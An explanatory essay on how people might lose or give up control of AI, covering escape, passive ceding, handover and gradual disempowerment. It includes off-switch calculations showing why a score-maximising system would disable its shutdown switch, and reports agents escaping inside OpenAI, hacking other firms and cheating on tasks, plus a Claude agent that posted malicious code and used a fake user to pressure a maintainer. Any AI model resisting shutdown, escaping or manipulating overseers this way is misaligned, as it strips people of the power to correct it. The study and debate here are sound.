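# Whether humans lose control of intelligent machines or give it up

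## What it means to have control, lose it and give it up

People have worried about losing control of their machines for at least as long as computers have existed. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared the problem to Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to do his chores and then cannot make it stop. The essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* traces this worry from Wiener to present-day fears that machines will overthrow humanity. People can also end up without control in ways that don't involve a runaway machine.

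In *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler contrasts two kinds of machine that make people uneasy. One is a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work, whose self-generated goals set it against humankind. The other kind is much more ordinary and includes self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and medical assistants. These machines do not generate their own goals, but people are ceding a good deal of control to them within their domains, or soon will.

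Wheeler sets a demanding standard for the first kind, starting from Margaret Boden's work. Boden graded a system's autonomy by how far its past experience shapes its behaviour, how far its inner mechanisms organise themselves instead of following an outside design, and how far it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous machine would also have to arrive at its own plan for its life and revise it as evidence came in.

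A self-driving car can kill someone without having long-term plans of its own. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car struck a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software detected her about six seconds before impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. With about one second left, it determined that the car had to brake hard, but the engineers had deliberately left automatic emergency braking out of that mode because false alarms might have made the car behave erratically. Wheeler draws a dilemma from the case. A car that has to consult a person before it classifies or acts is not really self-driving and loses the benefits of the technology, while a car that doesn't have to consult anyone exposes people to its errors.

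He also thinks the two kinds of machine are connected. He suggests, while admitting this is speculative, that one remedy for the milder kind might be a machine that can reflect on how its actions affect sentient beings. That would be a step towards the full autonomy that people fear, and the outcome would then depend on the machine having some empathy for humankind.

### Setting goals and getting them

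Both halves of Wheeler's contrast use the word "control", which AI risk researchers have often left undefined. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed how research papers and governance frameworks define *loss* of control, and found the definitions too varied to yield a common one. They generally describe people losing the ability to manage or direct AI systems, with little detail about what control people had before.

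*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill that gap by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals have to be within reach, so nobody controls a lottery by hoping to win it. They also must not come about on their own, so humanity does not control the sunrise. The definition is mostly about people and only indirectly about machines. Power over a particular machine matters only if it helps people achieve their goals. The paper gives the comparison of a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry after a great harvest.

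On one account, control has four requirements. The first is that people can set goals and change them. A city that lets an AI system run its water pumps, for example, must be able to set goals for its water supply and change them when a drought makes last year's targets unsuitable.

Second, it needs a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Gauges measure the pressure, someone or something decides what to do, valves open or close, and the gauges measure the pressure again. A break at any point stops the loop from working.

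Third, the system needs enough capacity to handle the disturbances it faces. Chin and colleagues take this from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose 1956 "law of requisite variety" holds that a regulator must have a suitable response to each disturbance. They distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do. A heater that is too small for a blizzard fails, and so does a powerful heater whose owner has set it never to run at full strength. Similarly, a spare pump doesn't help the city if no one has permission to start it.

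The fourth requirement is alignment, which means that the parts of the system have to pursue goals that serve the whole. They do not have to share every goal. A delivery company has no reason to care whether its driver is learning the guitar, as long as the parcels arrive. But a pumping system that cuts the electricity bill by letting the water pressure drop at night is misaligned with a city that needs its fire hydrants to work.

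The third and fourth requirements are in tension, because rules that keep a part under control usually also limit what it can do when something unexpected happens. For example, if a city forbids its pumping system to do anything unusual, the system is safer on most days but less useful in a flood.

This framework is good for finding where control has failed, but weaker for judging how much the failure matters. Chin and colleagues deliberately let the context determine what "attainable" and "reliably" mean. They also accept that the four requirements overlap, so the same failure can be seen as a refusal to change goals or as misalignment. The framework is also so broad that missing a train counts as a loss of control. They answer that such losses happen all the time and that the ones to fear are those from which people cannot recover.

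### Whose control, and at what level

On this definition, it makes little sense to ask whether "humans" are in control without saying which humans and of what. Chin and colleagues define a function *f*(*g*, *s*) that equals "yes" when *g* is an attainable goal and *s* is a system that reliably achieves it. Someone is in control of *g* if they have a system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. Being in control of *g* doesn't imply being in control of a different goal *h*, even if *h* is a step on the way to *g*. For example, a shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes without controlling any single sheep.

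Control can belong to a person, a company, a country or humanity as a whole, and one of them can have it when another does not. If a delivery driver steals a truck and its cargo, the company loses control of them to the driver.

Writers on AI often have one particular party in mind when they discuss control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer their system. By that test, no control has been lost if the firm that built a city's pumping system can still steer it, even if the residents have no say at all. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* makes a similar complaint about the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which is told from the designer's point of view. Its counter-example is a teenager who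 has very little control over her technology even though no machine has rebelled against its maker. She barely understands her hand-me-down laptop, and intruders have turned it into a listening device.

People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. Suppose the pumping system sent the control room ten thousand false leak alarms in an afternoon. The operators would lose control of the network, but the software would gain no power. Chin and colleagues describe similar real cases in which courts face large amounts of fake AI-generated evidence and research journals receive more machine-written submissions than they can check. Several parties can also lose control at the same time. Three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the business market for access to large language models in late 2025, so a fault at one of them could disrupt many firms at once.

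### What people lose when machines gain power

People do not necessarily lose whatever power machines gain. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) supposes for the sake of argument that AI systems acquire a great deal of power, and asks whether this would disempower humans.

Whether people lose out when AI systems gain power depends on the kind of power. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to through the wealth that follows, and the patients gain it through better health. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power, because money and resources help with almost any goal, is about power-to. Bales says that concluding from this argument that people will lose out shifts from one sense of the word to the other. The conclusion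 needs further premises, for example that the machines take resources people need, or use what they have gained to get power over people.

If such premises do hold, he distinguishes three things that people might suffer:

- **Domination** is illegitimate power over people. An honourable basketball coach has power over the team but holds it with the players' consent and for their good, so the coach does not dominate them. Bales allows that domination can exist even when the powerful party never uses its power, though his own argument concentrates on cases where it does.
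- **Incapacitation** is the loss of people's power to build decent lives, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning.
- **Disenfranchisement** is the loss of human influence over where civilisation goes.

People can have resources and live well without having much control. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources and flourishing there while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would then have no say in most of what happens.

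Bales thinks the most radical outcomes would require AI systems with very large, long-range goals, and he calls the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative. He considers only cases in which AI systems actively seize power. He mentions but sets aside the possibility that AI might make the world too complicated for people to understand and shape. This scope excludes much of what Wheeler's second kind of machine might do.

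### Four endings for a city's water pumps

Two questions distinguish most of the ways people can lose or give up control: whether the machine resists, and whether people decided to give control up. Uuk and colleagues borrow a version of the first question from the *International AI Safety Report*, which divides "active" loss of control, where AI systems work against human oversight, from "passive" loss, where people delegate more and more until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The second question is also needed to distinguish people who drift into dependence from people who vote for it.

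Suppose the city starts cautiously and has an operator approve each change the AI system proposes to the pumps before it takes effect. This arrangement is known as having a *human in the loop*. The arrangement works well, the approvals come to seem like a formality, and after a while the city lets the system act by itself and gives the operators an override switch instead.

In the first ending, the operators see that the system is depriving one district of water and reach for the override, but the system has blocked it. This is *escape*, the route on which a machine acts against people's attempts to direct or stop it. Alignment is the first requirement to fail, because the system now pursues something the city does not want. The blocked override then breaks the last step of the city's loop, because the operators can see the fault and know the remedy but cannot act. Misalignment alone would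 not have made the city lose control. Uuk and colleagues note that people can sometimes control a misaligned system through good enough safety measures, and in this case a hand-operated valve might do. In Bales's terms, a machine that can shut off water to any street dominates the residents, and if it leaves them without water for long, it incapacitates them too.

Many authors use the phrase "loss of control" only for this ending. Uuk and colleagues leave passive and delegated routes out of their study and focus on systems that seek power because, they argue, a machine that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is only unpredictable. That is a fair reason to study escape first, but it doesn't show that the city is fine in the other endings. In the broad sense, *loss of control* covers any serious decline in people's control, whatever the route.

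In the second ending, the override works perfectly, but after ten years nobody left can run the pumps. The operators who knew the network have retired, and the city saw no need to replace them, so pressing the switch would only make things worse. This is *passive ceding*, in which people stop exercising control through many small steps, without ever deciding to give it up. The city has lost the capacity to take over, even though the machine may be doing exactly what its makers and the city intended. This is a problem for Uuk and colleagues' claim that alignment with the developer's aims is sufficient for control. It may be sufficient for the developer, but the city has no way of coping when the system breaks down.

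Some evidence suggests that skills fade like this. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people solved problems with an AI assistant until the experimenters removed it without warning. Those people then solved 57% of the test problems on fractions, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. A short experiment on fractions is very different from ten years in a pumping station, but the effect is in the expected direction. Passive ceding can also be reversed. The payments company Klarna shrank its workforce after its AI assistant took over two-thirds of customer-service chats, then admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. It is presumably easier to find people who can answer customers than people who know a particular city's pipes. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues put forward the hypothesis of *gradual disempowerment*, which holds that the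 same process across the economy, culture and the state could end in a permanent loss of human influence.

In the third ending, the council votes to give the system permanent authority over the water supply. This is *handover*, a deliberate transfer of lasting authority to machines. The loop may run smoothly, capacity may be ample, and the system's goals may exactly match those the city had on the day of the vote. But control also requires the ability to reset goals, which the city no longer has. If residents later decide they would rather have a fuller river and shorter showers, they cannot make that the goal. The city has therefore lost control of its water supply, even if the water is better than before.

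Wheeler points out that giving up control can be perfectly rational, as when tennis players spin a racquet to decide who serves first, and the philosopher Sven Nyholm has questioned whether control over others is a good thing to have at all. But the spin decides nothing else about the match. A council that votes to give up control of its city's water permanently is in control when it votes, since it sets a goal and achieves it, but later councils cannot reverse the decision. On the scale of one city's water, they suffer what Bales calls disenfranchisement.

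A handover can also turn into an escape if a later council tries to take the authority back and the machine blocks the attempt. How likely this is depends on how the machine is built, and the council that voted to make the handover permanent may have had no way of knowing.

In the fourth ending, the city keeps trained operators. The machine forecasts demand and suggests settings, while the operators question the forecasts, propose their own settings and run some shifts by hand. This is *partnership*, in which people and machines both contribute to decisions and neither simply commands or approves. It differs from having a human in the loop, where an operator who approves finished proposals doesn't need to know how to make one. All four requirements can hold in a partnership. The council can still change the goals, the operators can read the gauges and work the valves, and the city has more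 capacity than the machine or the staff would give it alone. Misalignment is also easier to catch when the operators form their own view of what the pumps should do.

That holds only as long as the operators do their share. Chin and colleagues describe research by Randazzo and others on management consultants who worked with generative AI. Consultants who probed and extended the machine's output at every stage gained skills, as did those who handed over selected subtasks but kept the judgement to themselves. A third group let the system do both the analysis and the evaluation, finished quickly, produced shallow work and learned nothing new. This group was still nominally working with an AI, and a control room could slip from the fourth ending into the second in the same way, with no change in staff or rules.

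## The view that machines will escape human control

People who expect machines to escape human control have been trying since the 1950s to explain why a capable machine might block its own override, even if it was built to pump water and has no obvious reason to. They argue that it could do so without being conscious or hating anyone, as long as it is very good at getting results and its goal differs slightly from what people want.

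### From Turing to Russell

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the problem in 1951. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a radio talk in which he imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought humanity ought to feel humbled even if that worked. In another passage from the same year, he expected machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control. Häggström (2021) traces the modern argument back at least to that passage in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

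Norbert Wiener's 1960 essay, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained how machines could do harm. He warned that people who start a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He also thought that people might be too slow to control a machine, like a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall. He rejected the claim that a machine can never outdo its programmer, because a draughts program had already learned to beat its author.

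In 1965, Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason to expect machines to pull ahead quickly. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The neuroscientist Christof Koch quotes the passage in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

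Bostrom, a philosopher, worried that machines might do exactly what their makers asked and still take ordinary goals to extremes nobody intended. A machine built only to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, and one built to make paperclips might cover the planet with paperclip factories.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, blames the way his field defines its task. In *Human Compatible* (2019) and the later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes a "standard model" of AI in which people give a machine an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works in chess, but outside the laboratory people can almost never write down everything they care about. Russell expects a capable machine to protect the objective it was given from interference, even by the people who gave it.

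### An argument in four premises

Together these texts give an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines will come to exceed people at nearly all intellectual work, including planning.
2. People cannot specify their goals completely and correctly, so a very capable machine will probably pursue something other than what they want.
3. Most goals give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown and to gain resources.
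4. If people try to stop a machine that plans far better than they do, the machine will prevail.

If all four hold, people will face a machine that works against them and that they cannot stop.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) support the premise that machines will exceed people by arguing, in *The Problem*, that nothing about the human level makes progress stop there. They cite the board game Go, where within about a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

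Russell gives an everyday example of a badly specified goal. Social media companies set their algorithms to maximise clicks. The obvious way is to learn what people like, but an algorithm can also get more clicks by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict, which nobody asked it to do.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which implies that a superintelligence would not automatically notice and correct such a mistake.

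The premise about shutdown and resources goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. These include staying in operation, gaining resources, improving oneself and keeping one's present goal from being changed. Writers on AI call this idea *instrumental convergence*. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off.

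The last premise has the least formal support and rests mostly on comparisons. For example, *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, speaking in Toronto in November 2026, compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, except that the gap in intelligence could be much larger.

Each premise needs its own evidence. A machine could have a wrong goal but be too weak to pursue it effectively, or be immensely capable but not interfere with its off switch. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that support for one step in such a chain is not support for the others.

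### The arithmetic of the off switch

The premise about shutdown is the easiest to state exactly. Suppose a system scores 10 points for finishing its task and 0 if people stop it first, and there is a 20% chance that they will. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it disables the switch, it loses 1 point but is certain to finish, so it scores 10 − 1 = 9. A system that maximizes its expected score will therefore disable the switch.

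This system resists shutdown only because the risk of shutdown lowers its expected score by 2 points, while resisting lowers it by 1. Nobody programmed it to want to survive. If engineers made the switch so hard to disable that trying would lower the score by 3, the system would leave it alone. But this protection weakens as the task becomes more valuable. If the task were worth 100 points, the same 20% risk would lower the expected score by 20, and the system would resist whenever doing so lowered it by less than that.

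Russell's answer is to change what the system is trying to achieve. In *Human Compatible* he proposes three principles:

- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
- The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is its main evidence about them.

Now suppose people press the switch only when finishing would be worth −20 to them, which happens 20% of the time. The system knows this, so it can infer from a press that finishing would be bad for them. If it disables the switch, it finishes in every case and can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) − 1 = 3. If it defers to people, it finishes in the good cases and stops in the bad ones, so it can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The system therefore serves its own objective better by leaving the switch alone.

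Hadfield-Menell and Russell, with two colleagues, proved a general version of this. They define the system's incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is what the action is worth to the person, π(U) is the probability that the person lets it go ahead, and E takes the average over what the system believes. The first term is the value of asking. The term after the minus sign is the value of the best thing the system can do without asking, which is either to act anyway or to switch itself off. In the example, asking is worth 8 and acting anyway is worth 4 before the cost of disabling the switch, so Δ is 4.

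Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that Δ is never negative when the person chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the system is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad. This is because free information can't make a decision worse on average. Unlike a person pressing the off switch, lightning stops good and bad actions alike, so the system learns nothing from a strike and has every reason to protect itself against one.

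### What Russell's answer assumes

The proof depends on people pressing the switch for good reasons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. The car is nearly certain what it should do, and the toddler pressing the switch would indicate almost nothing about whether the car is driving badly.

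A few variations on the example show how the two interact. Finishing is still worth 10 when it goes well and −20 when it does harm, and disabling the switch lowers the payoff by 1.

| Chance that finishing does harm | When people press the switch | Value of deferring | Value of disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Only when finishing would do harm | 8 | 3 |
| 20% | Also in a fifth of the harmless cases | 6.4 | 3 |
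| 20% | Half the time, at random | 2 | 3 |
| 1% | Only when finishing would do harm | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| 1% | Also in a fifth of the harmless cases | 7.9 | 8.7 |

When people never make mistakes, the system defers even if it is 99% sure of itself. When they sometimes press the off switch for no good reason, the system defers if it is doubtful but not if it is confident. This is a problem because a system that keeps learning what people want will usually become more confident. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that, in a model where imperfectly rational people signal their preferences, the machine leaves its switch alone only if it is still uncertain.

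Engineers can't keep control of a machine by making it doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty asks for permission so often that it becomes too inefficient to be useful. The designer has to choose a level of uncertainty that suits how well the people overseeing the robot can judge its actions. If a city's operators have forgotten how its pumps work, their judgment will be closer to a toddler's than to that of the rational person in the proof.

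A more basic assumption is that the machine is trying to satisfy human preferences. Developers train current systems partly by rewarding answers that score well, and a system that pursues the score has no reason to treat a press of the switch as useful advice. Cohen (2026) argues in *The loss of control of AI* that agents trained to maximise long-term reward have an incentive to secure complete control over that reward, which means blocking human control. He lists some remedies, such as training a system to imitate people or to care only about the near future. All seem to make the system less capable, so a company that adopts them when its competitors don't risks falling behind.

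Russell also acknowledges problems that his proposal leaves unsolved. People disagree with each other, so a machine that serves many of them has to weigh their conflicting preferences. Those preferences also change, and it might be easier for a machine to change what people want than to give them what they want now. The off-switch result is best read as proof that a machine could have a reason to accept shutdown, but it doesn't show how to train such a machine.

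### How fast machine intelligence can grow

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes Good's inference that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* he argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks. If machines did 90% of AI research instantly and the other 10% continued at its old speed, the whole would go only ten times faster. Chips and energy also have physical limits, and extra computing power has often produced less than proportional gains in ability.

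These are good reasons to doubt that a machine would improve itself without limit over a weekend. They weaken the escape argument less, because its first premise requires machines to overtake people but not at any particular speed. In *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, Collier complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares never explain in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, why they expect an intelligence explosion, even though the rest of their argument depends on it. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that an explosion may well happen but that the core of the case doesn't depend on one.

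The speed of improvement still affects how well people can prevent escape. If machines improve slowly, people will see many weaker systems misbehave before they meet one they can't stop, and they can learn from each failure. An intelligence explosion could leave them only one chance. So if Thorstad's objection is right, escape is easier to prevent but still possible.

Recent progress has also made the gradual version look less remote. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that a machine will be able to fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year.

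### Whether a clever machine would keep a bad goal

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will exceed people is about *general* intelligence, which includes every human cognitive ability, while the claim that intelligence can go with any goal is about *instrumental* intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goal one has. They argue that a machine with superhuman general intelligence would also be superhuman at ethics, so it would surely see that turning people into paperclips is wrong and choose a better goal. They tried to repair the argument by using one sense throughout, and tentatively concluded that it can't be done.

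They give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. They ask why it would never work out that killing everyone is bad, when believers in the escape argument readily imagine it working out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent.

Häggström answers that the machine could consider that thought and still have no reason to act on it. A machine needs some standard to choose between goals, and the only one it has is its present goal. If a paperclip-maximising machine considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is usually the one it already has.

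There are exceptions, but they are not very comforting. Häggström imagines a paperclip-maximizing machine that meets a stronger one. The stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first adopts an ecological goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine agrees because changing its goal will result in more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until something better came along. This reply keeps the argument consistent, but much still depends on what goals real machines will have. Training might produce a machine open to moral argument, and no definition rules that out. Häggström leaves open how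 often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, as well as some questions about what would follow if moral truths hold regardless of anyone's goals.

So Müller and Cannon have found a way the argument could fail that the orthogonality thesis can't rule out. But people would be taking a large risk if they built a superintelligence with the wrong goal and counted on it to improve its morals.

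### Machines without drives

Some critics say that a machine will have no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to protect itself, because it need not have the fear of death that evolution gave animals. The off-switch arithmetic is a direct reply, since the system there has no such instinct and disables the switch anyway. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* makes a similar point with a chess program, which "aims" at checkmate in the sense that it picks moves that lead there, whether or not it wants to win as a person does. A machine can have an aim in this sense without the self-generated life plan in Wheeler's account of full autonomy.

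However, the reply applies only to a system that plans ahead, connects its own shutdown with failure and has some way to prevent that shutdown. A program that answers one question and has no further goal gains nothing from staying on. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that resources or continued operation could become useful to a system, but say it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. But customers pay for systems that carry out long tasks in unfamiliar conditions, and those systems meet the requirements.

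Another objection assumes for the sake of argument that the machine is cunning and has a bad goal. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, says that writers on AI risk treat the physical world like a chessboard, where the better player always finds a way to win. In the real world, building a machine civilisation requires hauling enormous amounts of material across the globe, and a worldwide attack is very hard to prepare unnoticed. This is a serious problem for scenarios in which machines exterminate humanity within a few years. But Kaveh is arguing about extinction, and a machine could become impossible to stop long before it could replace the world's factories, perhaps while it still needed people to run them.

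### What holders of the view expect now

Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the strongest form of this view. *The Problem*, which they wrote with Bensinger and others, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. It argues that such a machine would very likely pursue the wrong goals, because nobody knows how to give it the right ones. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described very smart machines with strange drives that rearrange the world for their own purposes, while people "die as a side effect".

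In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) review the year since their book came out. They describe AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face. They say groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. This resembles what the argument predicts, although the agents were still far from the machine in its last premise, which people cannot defend themselves against.

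Paul Christiano said in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if AI development goes on as fast as possible.

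A week later, in *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked Christiano about the coming year. Christiano said the risk of takeover was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went as fast as they could. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. These are one expert's judgements, but he is unusually clear about what they depend on. The estimate of even odds covers three years without a slowdown, while the 10% estimate covers one year and allows for a possible slowdown.

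He explains the cause much as Russell does. Training rewards a system for getting a high score, which it can do without aiming to help anyone. Field reports that he described one example, a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, then used a fake user to press the human maintainer into accepting it.

Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how bad the odds are and what a takeover would mean. They expect everyone to die, while he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would. He would count a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if everyone lived. He also expects better grading of AI systems' work to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, according to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI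 systems will find a solution while improving themselves. Mowshowitz calls losing control in 2027 realistic but unlikely, though he has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived that year.

They also stress different remedies. Bensinger and colleagues think governments could still avert catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive policy response. Christiano's most immediate demand is narrower. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its work and race ahead. He was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people share his view.

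## The view that people will give up control without deciding to

Passive ceding is the fear that people will come to depend on a machine little by little, and that nobody will try to override it as a result. This fear is older than the escape argument, in which people try to override a machine and it blocks them. Writers described passive ceding long before anyone had built an electronic computer.

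### From Butler to Dennett

In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published a letter in a Christchurch newspaper titled "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals, and that people were becoming more subservient to machines as more people spent their lives tending them. He expected machines to treat people as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need human servants. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, and wrote that if people objected that this was impossible, it proved their servitude had already begun.

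In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, music and conversation at the press of a button. The Machine never turns against anyone, but each worker knows only one part of it, and eventually nobody understands the whole. When faults appear, people complain to a committee and then get used to them. Finally the apparatus that does the repairs breaks down too, the Machine stops, and the civilisation dies.

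In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the technology they have. A city might start out wanting good water and end up wanting whatever its pumping software can measure. It would then be meeting its goals, but only because the software had shaped them.

In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage on the same theme in the magazine *Wired*. He had read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning, on the next page, that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy condemned the killings but thought that the argument needed an answer. Kaczynski wrote that people would drift into dependence on machines because the machines' decisions brought better results, rather than hand over power on purpose or lose it in a revolt.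 Eventually the decisions that kept society running would be too complex for any person to make, and turning the machines off would "amount to suicide". The passage also predicts that if people did keep control of the machines, a tiny elite would hold it.

Unlike Kaczynski, who described machines that make better decisions than people, the philosopher Daniel Dennett worried about machines that make worse ones. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he warned that people would overestimate how much their tools understand and cede authority to them too early, far beyond the tools' competence.

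### Why institutions have needed people

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* traces the present form of the view to Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, in which misaligned AI leads humanity to go "out with a whimper". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea into the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment in *Position* (2025). They argue that disempowerment could happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do and without machines working together to seek power.

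The argument begins with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a company needs staff. Anyone who treats these people badly enough faces strikes, desertion or revolt. People easily overlook this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it. The closest example is a state that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes and so has less need to attend to its citizens.

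Machines then become cheaper and better substitutes for people. Firms replace their staff, who lose their wages and the power to strike. This can begin well before machines work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants first.

Machines produce more and more of the culture people consume, including songs, news, arguments and companionship. A belief that ruined its followers used to have trouble spreading, because a society that adopted it could no longer feed or defend itself. If machines do the farming and the fighting, such a belief can spread more easily.

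Government officials come to rely on AI for advice, drafting and enforcement. A government has less need of its citizens' work when it taxes the profits of AI companies, and less reason to fear public anger when its police are automated.

Machines may also follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. Employees of a company that profits from keeping customers hooked sometimes leak memos to the press or refuse to help, but machines doing the same work might not.

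These changes would be more dangerous together than one at a time, because a loss of influence in one area makes it harder to correct a loss in another. When companies mistreat workers, voters can demand new laws, and when a government abuses its power, newspapers and wealthy opponents can resist it. But companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

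Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have a shrinking share of the influence over what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need to live. The first can lead to the second, because people need a lot of land, energy and clean air, and those without influence may be unable to stop others from using these for something else. The argument supports the relative form better, because the absolute form also requires that the systems running the economy would take those resources if they could and that nobody with power would stop them.

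Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues are, if anything, too cautious. He expects people to give up control this way by default, even if each machine faithfully does what its user asks. In one summary he cites, the "gradual" process takes perhaps five to ten years, and he thinks people could pass the point of no return sooner.

### Ten firms that would all rather not

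Everyone can give up control even when nobody wants that result. Suppose ten firms compete, and each can delegate its decisions to a machine. A firm that delegates gains 3, but its choice also makes each of the ten firms, including itself, lose 1. The loss might come from fewer customers with wages to spend, or fewer people who know how to do the work if the machines fail.

| Firms that delegate | Result for each of them | Result for each other firm | Total for all ten |
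|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −7 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 | −28 |
| 10 | −7 | – | −70 |

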